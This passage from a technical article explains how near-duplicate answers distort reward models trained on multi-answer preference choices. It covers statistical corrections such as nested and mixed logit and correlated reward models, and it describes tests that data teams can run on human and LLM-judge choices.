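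Training on these more varied answers made preferences much easier to learn. When Zhang and colleagues tuned models towards a chosen value, win rates against the original model rose from near 50% to around 70–90%. But a single simulated judge labelled each dataset according to one value, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would still learn the majority's preference from people who disagree.

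A varied set of answers can still contain more of one kind than another. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, three answers come from the new instruction and the fourth is a default answer from Meta's Llama model. Zhang and colleagues found that default answers lean strongly towards secular values and self-expression. If the default answer resembles one of the other three, those two answers will split the choices of people who like that kind.

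Their separate survey of 15,000 people similarly offered a balanced answer, one answer for each end of a value scale, and a default Llama answer. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default. Under IIA, this wouldn't affect the odds among the other three. But suppose 60% of people want a secular answer, 40% want a traditional one, and half of the first group picks the default because it is also secular. Leaving out those choices lowers the measured secular share from 60% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues also publish results that include the default answer, so readers can check how much the exclusion matters.

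Developers can also remove near-duplicates before people choose, which can work even if they miss some. Removing one of the three GPT-4 answers from the Oppenheimer queries changes GPT-4's fitted lead from −0.25 to +0.15, and removing two restores the correct 0.85. But it is hard to decide what counts as a duplicate. Two warm replies may appeal to the same people despite sharing few words, and two answers to a factual question may be nearly identical but differ in the one number that matters.

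A developer can also merge duplicates after people have chosen, by counting a pick of any GPT-4 answer as a pick of the GPT-4 group. This gives the correct 70 to 30 split. Deleting two GPT-4 answers from every query and discarding the records in which someone picked them leaves 23.3% of the original picks for the remaining GPT-4 answer and 30% for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's share is again 43.75%.

### Correcting for the size of each group

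If people have already chosen from unbalanced sets, the developer can put the correction into the loss. Let g(y) be the number of answers in the query that belong to the same group as y, counting y itself. The corrected model is

P(y | Y) is proportional to exp(r(y) − ln g(y)).

In the Oppenheimer queries, each GPT-4 answer now has a third of its former weight, so the three together count as much as one. The fitted lead becomes ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, which restores the 70 to 30 odds. The developer subtracts the logarithm only during training and uses r(y) as the score afterwards.

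This is an extreme case of the nested logit described earlier, whose parameter, here called κ, falls from 1 for unrelated answers to 0 for equivalent ones. If the answers within each group are equally good, the odds of picking from a group of a answers over a group of b are

exp(lead) × (a/b)^κ.

The ordinary softmax model assumes κ = 1, and the full correction assumes κ = 0. Using the wrong value causes errors. For example, if choosers really treated the three GPT-4 answers as unrelated, they would pick one of them 87.5% of the time, and the full correction would estimate GPT-4's lead as 1.95 instead of 0.85. A developer who isn't sure which value applies should estimate κ from queries with different mixes of answers.

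Replies are harder to group than buses because the standard nested logit puts each option in a single group, while a reply can resemble one reply in tone and another in length. Tang and Feng list nested logit among the possible replacements for the softmax but don't train with it. Nobody seems to have published a language model tuned with it.

### Modelling several groups of people

The mixed logit groups people instead of answers. Each group has its own scores, and the probability of a choice is the average of the groups' softmax probabilities, weighted by group size. If 70% of people strongly favour GPT-4 answers and 30% strongly favour GPT-3.5 answers, the model predicts that 70% will pick GPT-4 from either a pair or a set of four.

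Two papers apply versions of this idea to language models. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) builds its theory on a population of several types, each with its own reward function. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces the fixed coefficient β in DPO training with a distribution, so that preference strength can vary between choices.

Letting preferences vary only in strength wouldn't prevent the reversal. Suppose a query has two warm replies and one blunt one, and 60% of people pick a warm reply. If every strength in the distribution is positive and warm replies score higher, the model predicts that more than two-thirds of people will pick a warm reply at every strength, and so on average too. To fit 60%, it must score warm replies lower than the blunt one. To prevent this, the model has to allow some people to prefer warm replies and others to prefer blunt ones.

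Mixed logit is also harder to fit. *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021) explains that the model's choice probabilities generally have no simple formula, so they must be approximated by simulation. Software for such models, described in *logitr* (2022), comes with advice to run the search from many random starting points, because the likelihood can have more than one peak. A model with a few discrete groups needs no simulation, but the search can still stop at a lower peak.

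Pairwise comparisons also can't show which answers are similar. In the pet example, dog, cat and feline each beat the others half the time. These results fit equally well whether "cat" and "feline" are synonyms or all three answers are unrelated. Only data on choices among all three can distinguish the two cases.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study the probit model, in which people's liking for different items follows a joint normal distribution. They prove that for any such population with three or more items, infinitely many others would produce the same pairwise results, so pairwise comparisons can't identify the correlations between items. Adding choices from sets of three identifies them. A better model therefore needs to learn from the larger sets that mislead a softmax model.

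Their guarantee requires a lot of data. It assumes that people rank all three items, and the number of rankings needed grows with the square of the number of items. For 110 separate messages, an error of ε would require on the order of 12,000/ε² rankings. In practice, a correlated reward model would have to learn similarity from features of the text, just as ordinary reward models learn scores.

In their simulations, the benefit could be large. In one, the items were equally popular on average but strongly correlated. Each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. A softmax model and a probit model trained on pairs were each right 50% of the time, and a probit model trained on sets of three was right 79% of the time.

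The improvement was much smaller on real data. Using sets of three raised accuracy from 66% for the softmax model to 68% on one set of sushi rankings and made no difference on jokes. On film ratings, both models were equally accurate when they had to rely on text features. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement modest and attribute this to strong average preferences in the data. None of these tests used answers from a language model.

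Modeling correlations still changed one practical recommendation, the best menu of two kinds of sushi. Under the softmax model, the best menu was two kinds of tuna, which appeal to the same people. Under the correlated model, sea urchin replaced one of the tunas, because although many people dislike it, it appeals to those who don't like tuna.

Knowing who made each choice makes groups much easier to find. A person who picks the warm reply in 60 of 67 queries clearly belongs to the warm group, while 67 anonymous picks could come from any mixture of groups. In Community Alignment, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators. After fitting the groups, the developer still has to decide whether the tuned model should serve the majority, write both kinds of answer or adapt to each user.

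### How longer lists affect choosers

Little direct evidence shows how people cope with longer lists of chatbot answers. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), crowd workers ranked 13 outputs per instruction. The researchers had first tested them on lists of five short sentences and later paid a bonus of at least $5 per round for good work. The study therefore shows that selected, well-paid workers can rank 13 outputs, but not whether they did so as reliably as they would have ranked four.

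*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) reports that annotators comparing pairs agree about 70% of the time on average. If the majority were the same size for every pair, it would be about 82%, large enough to prevent a two-group reversal in any set of four. But annotators would also agree 70% of the time if they were unanimous on 40% of the prompts and evenly divided on the rest, and larger sets can reverse an order on those divided prompts.

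Agreement rates from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable. In the Oppenheimer population, two people choosing between one GPT-4 answer and one GPT-3.5 answer agree 58% of the time. With three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, they pick the same answer only 25% of the time, because people who prefer GPT-4 answers choose among the three at random. They still pick answers from the same model 58% of the time. A developer who sees this drop in agreement might blame fatigue, even though people are choosing as carefully as before.

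Real fatigue has a different effect. If some choosers stop reading and click an answer at random, every gap shrinks, but no order reverses as long as others still choose carefully. When 20% click at random, GPT-4's share of the picks in the sets of four rises from 70% to 71%, closer to its 75% share of the answers shown, and its fitted lead moves from −0.25 to −0.20. In pairs, its lead falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

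Tired people may also click the first answer every time. If the developer shuffles the answers for each query, this does the same damage as random clicking, and *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* randomises positions for this reason. If one source's answer always appears in the same position, these clicks count falsely for or against that source. Developers can check for this simply by counting the picks by position. With four shuffled answers, each position should get about a quarter of the picks.

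Shuffling takes more computation when a language model does the choosing. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) says the usual way to handle order effects in pairs is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging the probabilities from both orders before picking the most likely verdict gave 73.1% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, while picking a verdict for each order and then combining them gave 56.7%. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put each answer in every position once.

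### Tests a data team can run

The easiest test uses existing records. For every query that mixes two kinds of answer, the team compares each kind's share of the answers shown with its share of the picks. It can define the kinds by source model, length or style. A kind needs attention if it wins most of the picks but makes up an even larger share of the answers shown, because a softmax reward model will score it below the other kind.

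This test can flag a possible problem but can't identify its cause. When GPT-4 answers fill 75% of the places and get 70% of the picks, the cause may be that a 70% majority prefers GPT-4 answers but splits its choices among them. But a population that satisfies IIA and prefers the GPT-3.5 answer in 56.25% of pairs would produce the same figures, and the softmax model would then be right.

To tell these cases apart, the team can show the same answers to some people in fours and to others in pairs, assigning people at random. GPT-4 should win 70% of the pairs if its answers merely split the choices, but only 43.75% if IIA holds. With 100 mixed pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so even a small trial would separate two such distant predictions. The results also give an estimate of the similarity parameter:

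κ = (log-odds of a GPT-4 pick in fours − log-odds in pairs) / ln 3.

The 3 in the formula is the ratio of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 answers in the larger set. With a ratio of 2, the same formula gives a rough κ for the decision models that Rajput and colleagues tested with paraphrased labels. κ is about 0.13 for Jev, which mostly split the share between the two wordings, and about 0.8 for Kev-4B, which scores each option separately.

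A team that can't run a trial can compare existing queries with different mixes. In a 60–40 population that splits its choices, people pick a warm reply 60% of the time whether a set of four has three warm replies, two or one. Under IIA, the figures would be 82%, 60% and 33%. This comparison is less reliable than the trial because the mix isn't random, and the base model may write more warm replies to prompts where more people want warmth.

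Economists would probably reach for a test that Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published in 1984. The analyst fits the softmax model to the full data, then removes some of the options, drops the records in which people chose them, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

(restricted estimate − full estimate)² / (variance of restricted estimate − variance of full estimate),

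and a value above 3.84 counts against IIA at the usual 5% level.

The test can miss the problem that matters here. With two warm replies and one blunt one, the choice rates in the 60–40 population are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Removing a warm reply and the records that chose it leaves 0.3 and 0.4. The blunt reply leads by ln(4/3) before and after, so the test does not detect the problem. This happens in any population if every query shows the same options and the model has one score for each, because dropping the records does not change the odds between the remaining options. The test has power only when the model uses features that vary between queries, such as length or tone. It also needs variances, which are hard to obtain for a large neural network, so a team would run it on a small model with a few such features.

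If language models choose among the answers, the team can repeat queries freely and test how consistent the judge is. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) proposes showing a judge the sets A, B, C and A, B, D, with A and B in the same positions, and counting how often the order of A and B flips. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) compares rankings of four options with rankings of three. Removing the correct answer considerably changed how the models ordered the rest, and removing a wrong answer changed it less but still noticeably.

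A judge can also favor an answer because of its label or position rather than its content. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which two labels stand for the same option, so each should get half the probability. A team can run the same test on preference data by entering one reply twice, as answers A and B. If the judge gives A 70%, the label or position is affecting its choices, and the team should correct for that before interpreting any difference between sets of two answers and sets of four.
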